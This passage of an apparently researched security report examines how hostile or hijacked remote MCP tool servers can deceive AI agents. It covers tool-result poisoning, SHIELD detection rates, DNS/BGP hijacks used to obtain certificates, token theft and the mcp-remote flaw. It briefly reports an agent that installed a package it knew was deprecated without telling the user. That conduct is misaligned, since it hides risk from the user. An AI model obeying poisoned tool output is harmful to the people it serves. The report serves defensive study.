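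General warnings in the prompt help only a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the models adopted false search answers 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. Zong and colleagues added a safety prompt to all their attack tasks, and the attacks' success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, which was not a statistically significant change.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main practical threat is silent sabotage of the agent's work, because attempts to steal data mostly failed. Their results only partly support this. Metadata omission and partial authorization failure, which they classify as both disrupting the task and leaking data, succeeded in more than 90% of sessions on average. In both attacks, the server removes the information the agent needs to recognize that something is private, without giving any suspicious order.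 The models were good at refusing to fetch secrets but often failed to protect data when its warning label was missing.

### SHIELD, a defence that learns from the honest phase

A single false result may contain nothing suspicious, but it can still differ from what the same server returned earlier. SHIELD, the defence that Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose, sits between the server and the agent and records a baseline during the honest phase. It then applies three checks to each later result:

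1. A structural check looks for suspicious field names, for empty results or fields where there used to be data, and for replies that omit the item the agent asked about.
2. A statistical check looks for numbers far outside their earlier range, added or missing fields, and unusual record counts or timing.
3. A language model compares the result with an earlier honest example and with the user's task, and judges whether it is plausible.

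If a check raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the result and sends the agent an error message instead. The main results use the flags from the structural and statistical checks.

With SHIELD, the overall attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 42.7%. The success rates in the table below are simple averages across the six models. The false positive rate is the share of honest results that SHIELD flagged, and accuracy is the share of all results it classified correctly.

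| Variant | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful service denial | 99% | 99% | 11.8% | 76.9% |
| Dependency hijack | 53% | 37% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Verification metadata omission | 91% | 42% | 1.0% | 60.7% |
| Partial authorization failure | 94% | 37% | 1.3% | 80.1% |
| Entity spoofing | 91% | 74% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| Semantic reversal | 88% | 39% | 7.6% | 73.3% |
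| Continuous feature drift | 77% | 40% | 2.8% | 67.6% |
| Tool scope escalation | 9% | 7% | 10.6% | 76.2% |
| Cross-tool lateral movement | 24% | 12% | 15.5% | 73.5% |

SHIELD could not reduce service denial, because detecting missing data does not restore it. SHIELD can only stop the agent from trying forever and identify the server as the cause. Entity spoofing also remained common, because genuine figures for the wrong company look normal in structure and range.

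SHIELD's accuracy was lowest for dependency hijack, at 24.5%, probably because this attack looks like an ordinary outage and SHIELD tolerates brief errors to avoid blocking honest servers. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in browser automation, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in repository management, where tool results are large and vary more.

The average false positive rate was 7.7% per call, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. But if errors were independent, a 15-call session with no attack would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923^15). Users who see so many false alarms may start to ignore alarms or turn the defence off.

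The tests probably also favour SHIELD somewhat, because its designers based the suspicious field names on their own list of attacks. An attacker they had not anticipated might leave different traces.

With SHIELD in use, delaying an attack works partly against the attacker, because the honest calls that get a server past its review also provide the baseline for detecting the later change. A server that is hostile from its first call provides no honest baseline, though an early review is more likely to catch it. An attacker could instead alter the data so gradually that no single step crosses the threshold. Rostamzadeh and colleagues have not yet tested SHIELD against attackers who adapt in this way.

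## How can DNS or BGP hijacking put an attacker in the server's place?

An attacker who cannot break into billing.example may still be able to direct its customers' clients to a different machine. The client stores only an address and relies on three systems to reach the right machine: the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses; the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes; and the certificates used by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS.

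### From a name to an encrypted session

Machines on the internet find each other by numerical IP addresses, so the client first uses a resolver to translate the name billing.example. The user's internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare may run the resolver. The resolver finds the domain's authoritative DNS servers, which hold its records, and gets the IP address from them. It then returns the address to the client and keeps a copy for a while. The operator chooses the authoritative servers through its account at a registrar, the company that sold it the name. Another company, a DNS provider, often runs these servers.

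The client then sends its messages to that IP address, usually across several independent networks. Each network uses BGP to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. BGP itself does not check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. If two announcements cover the same address, routers prefer the smaller block, and if the blocks are the same size, they usually prefer the route through fewer networks. Engineers write block sizes with a slash; a /24 contains 256 addresses and a /23 contains 512.

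When the messages arrive, the client and the machine at the other end set up a TLS session. The machine presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a particular public key belongs to billing.example. The client checks the name, expiry date and signature, and accepts only CAs on a list that comes with its software. The machine must also prove that it holds the matching private key. The client sends an MCP request, with the bearer token attached, only after these checks succeed.

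An attacker who has only diverted the traffic fails at the certificate check. The attacker can copy the server's real certificate, which is public, but can't use it without the private key. The attacker can also make a self-signed certificate for the same name, but no CA on the client's list has signed it. A client that checks certificates closes the connection before it sends the token, so the attacker causes only an outage. Diverting the traffic is enough if the client's developer has turned off the check, or if the server's address begins with `http` rather than `https`.

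The attacker can get past the certificate check by obtaining a genuine certificate. Before issuing one, a CA has to establish that the applicant controls the domain. It usually does so automatically, by giving the applicant a random value and then looking for it in the domain's DNS records or on its website. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues point out in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* that the CA often has to fetch the value over unencrypted HTTP, because the website may not have a certificate yet. The CA's check therefore depends on the same DNS and routes as everyone else's traffic. If the attacker diverts that check too, the CA finds the right value on the attacker's machine and issues the certificate.

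### Ways to divert a client

The most direct method is to take over the operator's account at its registrar or DNS provider, for example with a stolen password. The attacker can then change the domain's records for everyone who looks them up, including the certificate authority (CA). Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) mentions such an attack on the security firm Fox-IT, in which the attackers used their control of its DNS to get a valid certificate.

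A domain can also lapse. If the operator goes out of business and stops paying for billing.example, somebody else can eventually register it. The new owner can get a certificate in the ordinary way, and clients that still have the server configured will connect and send their old tokens. Those tokens may be worthless by then, but the agents will still read the new owner's tool definitions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* lists a similar attack, in which an attacker claims abandoned package names and code repositories.

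An operator can lose control of a subdomain in a similar way. Suppose it ran the tool server at mcp.billing.example on rented cloud hosting, then cancelled the hosting but forgot to delete the DNS record. If the hosting company lets another customer claim the same host name or IP address, that customer receives the requests sent to mcp.billing.example. The customer can then get a certificate for the subdomain by placing a CA's random value on the website, though not for billing.example itself.

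The fourth method is poisoning, in which the attacker plants a false answer in a DNS resolver's cache. This diverts only the people who use that resolver. A certificate authority has its own resolvers, so poisoning an internet provider's resolver doesn't get the attacker a certificate.

Finally, the attacker can announce a false BGP route for the addresses of the tool server or of the domain's authoritative DNS servers. If the route covers the DNS servers, the attacker can give false answers to any resolver whose queries follow it.

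The table refers to two defences: DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS records, and the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which holds signed statements of which network may announce which addresses.

| Method | Can the attacker get a valid certificate? | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the registrar or DNS account | Yes | Strong login and a transfer lock on the account; a pinned server key in the client |
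| Lapsed domain | Yes, as the new owner | Renewing the domain; removing the server from clients; a pinned server key |
| Abandoned subdomain record | Usually, for that subdomain | Deleting the record before cancelling the hosting |
| Poisoned resolver | Only by poisoning the CA's resolver too | The client's certificate check; DNSSEC |
| False BGP route | Yes, if the route also diverts the CA's check | RPKI; certificate checks from several network locations |

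### MyEtherWallet: a hijack without a valid certificate

On 24 April 2018, attackers used a false route to rob users of MyEtherWallet, a website for managing the cryptocurrency Ether. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) reconstructs the attack from routing records. Amazon ran the site's authoritative DNS servers and announced their addresses in /23 blocks. At 11:05 UTC, the network of eNet, an internet company in Ohio, began announcing /24 blocks inside them, and routers that received these smaller blocks preferred them to Amazon's. Cloudflare notes that one of eNet's customers may have been the source.

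For about two hours, the attackers received DNS queries meant for Amazon's servers. They answered only those for myetherwallet.com, giving the address of a fake site hosted in Russia, so the other domains on those servers appeared broken. The false route reached only part of the internet. It poisoned Cloudflare's public resolver in eleven locations, including Chicago and Sydney, while the resolver's other locations worked normally. Users could be sent to the fake site even if their internet provider had not accepted the route, as long as they used a resolver that had received a false answer.

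The fake site had a self-signed certificate, so browsers showed a warning. Some users clicked through it, and Virus Bulletin puts the theft at about $150,000. The founder of MyEtherWallet gave the same explanation in CryptoSlate's *MyEtherWallet Compromised as Hackers Make Their Way with over $150K* and said that most victims had been using Google's resolver.

This attack would probably have failed against a tool server, because an unattended MCP client has nobody to click through a certificate warning. But the attackers could have avoided the warning. On a mailing list for network operators, Bates (2018) asked that same day why they had used a self-signed certificate when anyone in control of a domain's DNS could easily get one signed by a certificate authority.

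### KLAYswap: a hijack with a valid certificate

Attackers got a signed certificate on 3 February 2022, when they stole about $1.9 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's web pages loaded JavaScript from developers.kakao.com, a site of the technology company Kakao, each time a user visited. The attackers hijacked the route to that site without touching KLAYswap's own servers.

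Kakao announced one of the site's two addresses as part of a /21 block of 2,048 addresses. At 1:04 UTC a route to a smaller block inside it, a /24, appeared, and routers around the world preferred it. A second /24, covering the site's other address, followed about an hour later. The new routes seemed to originate from Dreamline, the company that had assigned the addresses to Kakao. The Record's *KlaySwap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022) describes Dreamline's network as a rogue network that the attackers used. According to the more detailed routing analysis in Internet Society's *KlaySwap* (2022), Dreamline was probably impersonated: the routes listed it as a direct neighbour of Zayo, a large carrier it had no direct connection to, so somebody on Zayo's network must have forged the origin.

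According to Birge-Lee and colleagues, the attackers first asked the CA ZeroSSL for a certificate for developers.kakao.com. The hijack sent ZeroSSL's check to their own machine, which let them pass it. They then served users a modified copy of Kakao's file over an encrypted connection that browsers accepted without a warning. When a user made a transaction, the added code sent the money to the attackers. The Record reports 407 such transactions from 325 wallets. Security firm S2W found that only KLAYswap's users received the malicious copy, while visitors to other sites that loaded Kakao's file got a clean one.

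The KLAYswap attackers got a legitimate certificate without tampering with DNS. Every resolver returned Kakao's correct addresses, but false BGP routes sent traffic for those addresses to the attackers. Cloudflare had written in 2018 that an attacker could get such a certificate only by poisoning a CA's resolver.

KLAYswap's pages fetched material from another company's server at every visit and accepted whatever arrived over a valid connection. An agent's client fetches tool definitions and results from a remote tool server in much the same way.

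None of the sources consulted documents a DNS or BGP hijack of an AI tool server, though a two-hour hijack of a small server could go unreported. This report infers the threat from attacks on websites, which use the same DNS, routing and certificate systems. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing MCP defences onto the parts of a system that would have to apply them, and found that most focus on tools and cover other parts, including the network connection, poorly.

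### What an impostor gains

Suppose an attacker diverts traffic for billing.example and holds a valid certificate. The first request from the bookkeeper's client contains her bearer token, which the attacker can use to impersonate the client to the real server. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on agents, lists leaked tokens as a way to impersonate an agent. Restricting the token to billing.example doesn't help, since the attacker uses it there. The attacker can call `get_invoice` with the stolen token and download the firm's invoices one by one, but does not get the accounting token stored on the real server. The stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it, which may be long after the hijack has ended.

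In older versions of MCP, an attacker can also steal a session identifier. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* describes how the attacker can then use it to inject commands into a session in progress. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so this attack applies only to servers and clients that still use an earlier version.

The attacker also reads what the agent sends and, like a hostile operator, can add a parameter to `get_invoice` to collect more data. Or the attacker can pass requests on to the real server with the stolen token and return the genuine definitions and invoices with only a bank account number changed. A hash of the definitions would then match because they are genuine.

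Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, measured how much an attacker who controls a tool's definition and results can influence an agent's behaviour. They adjusted a malicious tool's definition to make the agent more likely to choose it, then used records of the agent's runs to refine what the tool returned. With the model GLM-4.6, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of cases on average. Attacks that aimed to steal data, damage the agent's working environment or derail its reasoning succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. In another scenario, the tool raised the agent's token use, which determines its running cost, to 32.4 times the normal level.

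Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on the same model they tested, so these figures may overstate what a hijacker could achieve in two hours against an unfamiliar agent. But a hijacker can skip the first stage, getting the agent to call the tool, because the agent already uses it.

An impostor also controls the server's login-discovery data, which specifies the login page the client opens. The impostor can reject the user's token, which makes the client restart the login, and then direct it to a fake page that collects the password. A careful user may wonder why a server approved months ago requires a new login, but many users would not, because logins often expire.

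In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), the security company JFrog showed that this data could also give an attacker control of the user's machine. The program mcp-remote lets applications that support only local MCP servers connect to remote ones. Affected versions passed the login address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a hostile server could send an address that ran a command. JFrog's researchers could run any command on Windows, but on macOS and Linux they could only start programs, with limited control over them.

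The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. JFrog lists connection to a "hijacked" server among the ways an attacker could exploit it, but its researchers ran their tests with a server they had made hostile themselves. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database records no known exploitation, but the US agency CISA made that assessment on the day of publication, when there had been little time for any.

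JFrog advises users who cannot update to connect only to trusted servers over HTTPS. This stops an attacker on the local network who intercepts an unencrypted connection, but not an impostor with a valid certificate who answers over HTTPS under a name the user trusts. The flaw also shows that a remote server, which normally has no access to the user's disk, is kept out only if the client has no such bug.

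### Stopping the false route

With RPKI, the holder of an address block publishes a signed record naming the network allowed to announce it and the smallest block that network may announce. Networks that validate routes discard any announcement that conflicts with a record. Kakao's addresses had no such records, and the Internet Society concludes that having them could have prevented the hijack or at least greatly limited its spread.

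An attacker can forge the list of networks in an announcement so that it appears to start from the authorised one. *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022), from APNIC, the IP address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that this is unlikely to work against Amazon because the forged route has to include an extra network, and routers prefer the shorter, genuine route. But routers compare route lengths only when the address blocks are the same size. If a record permits smaller blocks than the owner announces, an attacker can forge a route to one of those, and it will be both valid and preferred.

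The Internet Society suggests two sets of records for Kakao. One would have left this opening because it permits /24 blocks inside the /21. Under that set, the hijackers' actual route would have been invalid because it named Dreamline, but they could have named Kakao's network instead. The other set permits only the /21, so a /24 route would have been invalid even if it named Kakao's network.

RPKI also depends on other networks using it. In June 2024 a Brazilian internet provider announced the address of Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, as its own. Cloudflare had a valid record, but several networks, including at least one of the largest carriers, accepted the route anyway. Qrator Labs' *Why BGP hijacking still threatens global networks* (2025) reports disruption in more than 300 networks in 70 countries. It also estimates that RPKI records covered about half of all announced blocks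 in 2024, up from the 35% that Birge-Lee and colleagues gave in 2022.

APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a July 2025 hijack in which the attackers applied to a multinational provider under another organisation's identity, and the provider connected them without verifying who they were. Inconsistent route validation let the false routes spread, and records that permitted overly small address blocks made some of those routes look valid.

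The operator of billing.example may be unable to publish a record. If it rents its server from a cloud company, the addresses belong to that company, so the operator can only choose a host that maintains good records.

### Making a fraudulent certificate harder to get

*Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) explains that an attacker can deceive a certificate authority (CA) by diverting only the traffic between the victim and that CA, which can be any one of several hundred. The attacker can have the certificate before anyone stops the hijack, even if monitoring detects it at once. The paper suggests, as one remedy, that CAs refuse to issue a certificate until the route to the domain has existed for some minimum time, which would force an attacker to keep up the hijack for more than a day.

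CAs have adopted a different remedy and now repeat the check from several places. A local false route may misdirect the check from one place, but the checks from the others will reach the real server and find the random value missing. Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020 and, according to Birge-Lee and colleagues, was still the only CA doing so two years later, when the KLAYswap attackers applied to ZeroSSL.

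All publicly trusted certificate authorities (CAs) must now repeat their check of who controls a domain from several remote locations. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, sets out the details in version 2.2.9 of its requirements, which took effect on 6 August. The minimum has been four remote locations since 15 June 2026 and rises to five on 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 km apart, and those that confirm the result must span at least two of the five regions served by the internet's address registries. If a CA uses up to five remote locations, one may fail to confirm the result. With four, an attacker has to deceive the CA's main location and at least three of the remote ones.

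The rules set no limit on how many times an attacker can try, although a CA may not combine confirmations from different attempts.

The Forum claims only that the checks can improve protection against false routes for blocks of the same size as the genuine ones. In both the MyEtherWallet and KLAYswap attacks, the false routes were for smaller blocks, which routers prefer wherever they receive them. Such a route can defeat the checks from every location at once, but it doesn't always spread that far. Cloudflare's resolver was unaffected in most places during the 2018 MyEtherWallet attack, so checks from several locations might have caught it. They would have been less likely to catch the KLAYswap attack, in which false routes for Kakao's addresses spread through two large carriers.

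RPKI can fill part of this gap. If the owner has published a strict record and the networks that connect a CA's remote locations discard invalid routes, a false route for a smaller block fails there too. The Forum requires those networks to take some measures against routing incidents. It recommends discarding invalid routes but does not require it.

A domain owner can also publish a DNS record, known as CAA, that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. An attacker then has to deceive one of those CAs, rather than whichever CA is easiest to deceive, unless the attacker controls the domain's DNS and can rewrite the record.

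DNSSEC protects against some of that rewriting. If myetherwallet.com had used it, the hijackers could not have signed their false answers, and any resolver that checks signatures would have rejected them. Many resolvers don't check signatures, but since 15 March 2026 a CA must check them from its main location when it verifies control of a domain. An attacker who forges answers for a signed domain might still divert some users, but would struggle to get the certificate needed to deceive their clients. DNSSEC doesn't stop an attacker who gets into the operator's DNS account, because the provider signs whatever records the account contains. It also doesn't stop a hijack like KLAYswap's that leaves the DNS answers unchanged.

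Certificate transparency helps the operator discover a fraudulent certificate after it has been issued. CAs submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which a domain's owner can watch for any it did not request. *F-PKI* (2021) reports obtaining a certificate from Let's Encrypt that appeared in the logs within a day. The owner could then have such a certificate revoked, but too late to protect the victims of a two-hour theft.

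Discovery still matters because the attacker can use the certificate again in a later hijack. Since March 2026, a new certificate has been valid for at most 200 days. A CA may also reuse a completed domain check for up to 200 days, so an attacker could request another certificate shortly before that period ends. In principle, a single hijack could give the attacker valid certificates for about 400 days.

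### What the client and the real server can check

Most of these defences depend on the operator, its hosting company, a CA or distant networks, so the bookkeeper's client can do little about them. But the client can pin the server's public key by recording it at approval and refusing to connect if a later certificate contains a different key, even if a recognised CA signed that certificate. Pinning would defeat every method in the table unless the attacker also steals the server's private key, because an attacker can use a fraudulent certificate only if they hold the matching private key.

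Operators replace their keys for good reasons, often whenever they renew a certificate, and a client that has pinned the old key then refuses to connect to the legitimate server. If this happens every few months, users will learn to approve each new key without investigating. Pinning works best when the operator agrees to keep the same key or publishes the next one in advance, which suits a firm with a few important suppliers better than an application with thousands of servers. DANE, which Cloudflare mentions, lets the operator publish the expected certificate or key in its DNSSEC-signed records. That makes replacement easier, but an attacker with access to the operator's DNS account can change those records too.

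Like any proof of identity, a pinned key does nothing against a hostile operator or a buyer who holds the genuine one.

In mutual TLS, both the client and the server have certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The client's certificate protects the real server against someone pretending to be the client, but it does not by itself protect the client against an impostor server, which can accept any client certificate and return false tool definitions and results. The client's proof is tied to that TLS session, though, so the impostor cannot reuse it to open its own connection to the real server.

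That property can make stolen tokens useless. A server can tie a token to the client's certificate and reject it on any connection authenticated with a different key. An impostor who receives such a token from the bookkeeper's client can't use it at billing.example, during the hijack or later.

DPoP, an internet standard for tying tokens to a key without client certificates, gives somewhat weaker protection here. The client attaches to each request a short signed proof that states the web address, the type of request and the time. A thief who copies only the token cannot make new proofs without the key. But an impostor at billing.example receives a fresh proof for the right address. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so the impostor could quickly forward the proof and token to the real server with a different tool call. Each captured proof should work only once and for a short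 time, and the attacker receives no more of them after the hijack ends. With an ordinary bearer token, the attacker could keep making requests until the token expired.

Tokens tied to a key protect the data on the real server, but the impostor can still send the agent false invoices while the diversion lasts.

### DNS rebinding is a different attack

Security advice for MCP often warns of DNS rebinding, which has a similar name but needs no hijack. The attacker uses a domain they own and changes its address at a chosen moment. Syed (2026) describes one version in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body. A tool server that fetches web pages checks that a requested name leads to a public address. By the time it connects, the same name leads to a private address inside the server's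 own network.

The version that threatens local MCP servers works through the user's browser. After the user visits the attacker's website, the attacker changes the site's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. The browser still treats the name as the same website, so it lets the page's scripts send requests to a server on the user's machine and read the replies. A local server that communicates with its client over standard input and output is not exposed, because it has no network address. One that listens on a local port can guard against the attack by rejecting requests that name an unfamiliar host or come from an unfamiliar website.

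## How does this differ from the risk of installed software?

A hostile operator, or someone who buys or hijacks a remote server, can change it without users noticing because they have its address but no copy of its code. Most defenses against third-party code assume that users have a copy, because they were designed for software that people download and install.

### How attackers get into installed software

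In a software supply-chain attack, an attacker puts hostile code into a component that other programs use, and the code reaches everyone who installs or updates that component. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 ways to do this while a package is being written, built or distributed, and links them to 94 real incidents. It leaves out attacks by a package's own maintainers, whereas users of a remote server have to worry first about its operator.

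One attack can spread far, because a package manager installs a package along with everything it depends on, often dozens or hundreds of other packages. IT Brew's *Developer tips* describes a 2026 attack on npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages. Attackers used a single stolen publishing token to compromise 633 package versions, which stole credentials from the developers who installed them.

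The usual defences for installed software rely on a released package being a fixed file. Package repositories generally don't let a publisher replace the contents of an existing version, so new code needs a new version number. A developer can record the version and hash of every package in a lock file, and the package manager then rejects anything else. A signature shows who released the file, and a provenance record shows which source code and build system produced it. Anyone can scan or read the code before running it, and users can return to the old version if the new one is hostile.

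Users can also delay installing updates. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours after a new version comes out, by which time most malicious releases have disappeared from the repository.

None of these defences is enough alone. A provenance record shows where a package came from but not whether it is safe, and the malicious packages in the npm attack carried valid provenance markers. Docker (2025) therefore combines several defences for the local servers in its MCP catalogue. It ties each server it builds to one revision of the source code, identified by a hash, and signs the result. Every night a program looks for newer revisions and proposes updates, which AI models review for hostile behaviour before a person decides whether to accept them. A reviewer who has the code can find a backdoor as small as the single line that postmark-mcp used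 to copy outgoing mail.

### One service, delivered in two ways

Suppose the operator of billing.example had published its server as a package for the bookkeeper's firm to run, instead of running it remotely.

| Question | Installed package | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the code? | The user has a copy | Only the operator |
| Who decides when it changes? | The user, unless updates are automatic | The operator |
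| Does everyone get the same version? | Usually, and users can compare hashes | Not necessarily, and users can't check |
| What evidence survives a change? | The old and new files, if somebody kept them | Whatever the client logged; the rest is up to the operator |
| Can the user go back? | Yes, by reinstalling the old version | No, the user can only disconnect |
| Where does the code run? | On the user's machine | On the operator's machine |
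| Can its text instruct a model? | Yes, if the package is a tool server; most packages send a model nothing | Yes |

With the package, the June change that steals the ledger would arrive as a new version. The firm could keep running the March version while somebody compared the two and found the added lines. If the theft was discovered later, an investigator could work out from the files what the code did. A customer who found the backdoor could also publish the file's hash so that others could check whether they had the same file.

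With the remote server, the bookkeeper can't postpone the change, because her next call runs whatever the operator has installed. She also can't wait three days for others to discover an attack, since everyone is always on the current version. She can disconnect, but then she has no invoice service, and the March version of `get_invoice` exists only if the operator kept it.

### Defences with nothing to act on

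Hashes, signatures and provenance records for code don't help a user who never receives the code. In the official MCP Registry, the record for one type of package must include a hash of the file, according to the registry's documentation, although the registry doesn't check the hash itself. The example record for a remote server in the registry's *Publishing Remote Servers* has a connection type, a URL and a version number, 2.0.0, but no hash, and nothing ties the version number to the code running at that URL.

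The MCP Registry also skips its package ownership check for remote-only servers, and it does not verify that the publisher controls the URL. In principle, somebody could list another company's URL under their own name.

Users also can't apply lock files, code scanners, local mirrors or rollback to a remote server, because its code isn't on their machines. The operator can use all of them. If billing.example locks its dependencies and reviews each update, it is less likely to install a compromised PDF library. But its customers have to trust that it does this, unless it offers something like remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program is running.

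### What users gain from remote servers

Users of a remote server don't have to run a stranger's code on their own machines. Penligent, a security company, quotes a warning in MCP's official guidance that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the client that starts them. A remote server gets none of those privileges unless the client has a bug like the one in mcp-remote.

Companies have a related reason to prefer servers they run centrally. In aicentral's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*, Randy Bias of the cloud company Mirantis argues that security teams cannot let unsupervised agents on developers' laptops reach health records or customer data. A central server lets the company manage logins and permissions in one place. The operator of such a server is often the user's own employer, which makes it safer than a stranger's server.

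The other advantage of remote servers is that one fix reaches everyone. Local servers lack this advantage, and agents still install ones that have been retired and will never be patched. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on research by Glow Labs, which reviewed real AI coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In one case, the agent passed over the server that GitHub maintains and chose a retired reference server from Anthropic. The researchers looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

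Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the retired servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the user's machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and will not fix it. Nobody has reported an attack that uses the flaw, but users and their agents have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. The number of people exposed is lower, since one machine can download a package repeatedly.

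Warnings may not solve the problem. One agent looked up a package, found that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Owners can't remove the packages, because npm lets them withdraw a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and the retired GitHub server had 185,239.

The code was on the user's machine, so the usual defences could have worked, but they missed these servers. The agents started them through npx, a launcher that leaves no list of dependencies for a scanner to read, and the flaws had no entries in the public vulnerability catalogue.

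The operator of a remote Puppeteer server could have fixed the flaw for all its users at once, or shut the server down. A hostile change reaches everyone just as quickly as a fix. An operator can also lose interest and leave a flawed server running, in which case its users can neither repair it nor see that it needs repair.

### A pinned server that kept changing

Installed servers can also change without the user's decision. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that the network security company Corelight found this in its own lab. An administrator's workstation was set to run one fixed release of a local MCP server. Over five weeks, with no change to its configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

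The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration fixed the server's version but not the versions of the packages it depended on. The project's lock file listed those versions, but uvx did not use it and selected them again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. This may also explain some of the drift that Chen and colleagues saw after they reinstalled identical versions.

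The changes were ordinary updates as far as anyone has reported, but a hostile update would have arrived the same way. It would also have had valuable access, since the MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. In June 2026, a worm attacked MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm. Updates that aren't malicious can also cause trouble. Zhao (2025) warned in a forum post, *PSA*, that a minor release of one package had broken most MCP tools started through uvx without pinned dependencies.

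The problem goes beyond one workstation. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public repository, either at every launch or when someone installed the server or built an image of it.

A user can stop this drift by freezing a server's packages. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files that contained hashes, turned off update checks and launched them directly. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen code goes out of date. In one frozen server, 40 packages were older than those uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. A frozen server that nobody updates ends up like the retired ones that Glow Labs studied.

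A local server with unpinned dependencies resembles a remote one, because other people decide when its code changes. But its files still pass through the user's machine. An investigator could compare 19 builds of one server, all with the same release number, because they were still in the launcher's cache.

Freezing a package has no effect on anything beyond the user's machine. Many local servers only pass requests to an online service. tianpan.co's *The MCP Server Graveyard* (2026) explains that when the service changes and the server doesn't, the tool's description still describes the old behaviour, and calls fail or the model produces a plausible guess that hides the mismatch. If the bookkeeper ran a frozen package that fetched invoices from billing.example, she would still receive the false bank account.

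### polyfill.io and the browser's hash check

Websites have faced a similar problem for longer, because many load scripts from other companies at every visit, as KLAYswap did. One popular source was polyfill.io, a free service whose script added missing features to older browsers. Willison (2024) explains in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* that the service generated different code for different browsers.

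In February 2024, a little-known company called Funnull bought the domain and acquired the project's GitHub account. The service's creator publicly told websites to remove the script immediately, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). Cloudflare (2024) later found traces of malicious scripts in its records from 8 June, and the security company Sansec exposed the attack on 25 June. The script was redirecting some visitors to a betting site.

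Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) put the number of affected websites at more than 100,000. cside, which sells protection against such attacks, says this was just the maximum number of results the search tool returned, and counts more than 490,000. The US Treasury announced sanctions on Funnull in *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* and accused it of buying a code repository and altering it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites.

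The code that Sansec published ignored desktop computers and anyone whose cookies marked them as a site administrator, and it waited two seconds if it found software that counts visitors. On most sites, it targeted mobile users who had arrived from another website, plus a random 10% to 20% of other mobile users, depending on the hour. A website owner who checked the page from a desktop computer would have seen nothing wrong. This attack followed a sale, and a hostile tool server could use the same kind of trigger.

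*More than 100K sites impacted by Polyfill supply chain attack* notes that the attack did not involve the polyfill package on npm, which developers download and keep.

Browsers already have a defence against altered scripts. W3C's draft standard *Subresource Integrity* (2026) notes that TLS and pinned keys authenticate only the server, not the content it delivers. It therefore lets a page's author put a script's expected hash in the page. The browser hashes the downloaded script and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. The author can also have the browser block all external scripts without a hash.

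A correct hash would have stopped Funnull's script, but polyfill.io was poorly suited to the check because it served more than one legitimate version of its script. The standard allows several hashes for one script, so a web developer could in theory have listed one for each version, but cside notes that keeping the list up to date would have been difficult.

For a tool server, the same kind of check works on the definitions but not on the code or the results.

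The polyfill.io attack also left more evidence than an attack inside a remote tool server would. The hostile code had to run in visitors' browsers, so Sansec could capture and decode it. But cside acknowledges that nobody can rule out other payloads, because Funnull could send each visitor something different.

Outsiders could also undo the damage. Cloudflare had made its own copy of the original code in February, and in June it began rewriting its customers' pages to load that copy instead. Outsiders could not do the same for billing.example, because they have neither its code nor its access to the firm's accounts.

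### Is this just ordinary cloud-vendor risk?

A sceptic could object that companies accepted this risk long ago. The bookkeeper's firm probably keeps its accounts with an online service whose code it has never seen and whose vendor can change it at any time.

The objection is right about several of the changes at billing.example. An operator who uses the accounting token to copy the ledger or falsifies a bank account commits a fraud that any online supplier could commit, whether or not a language model is involved.

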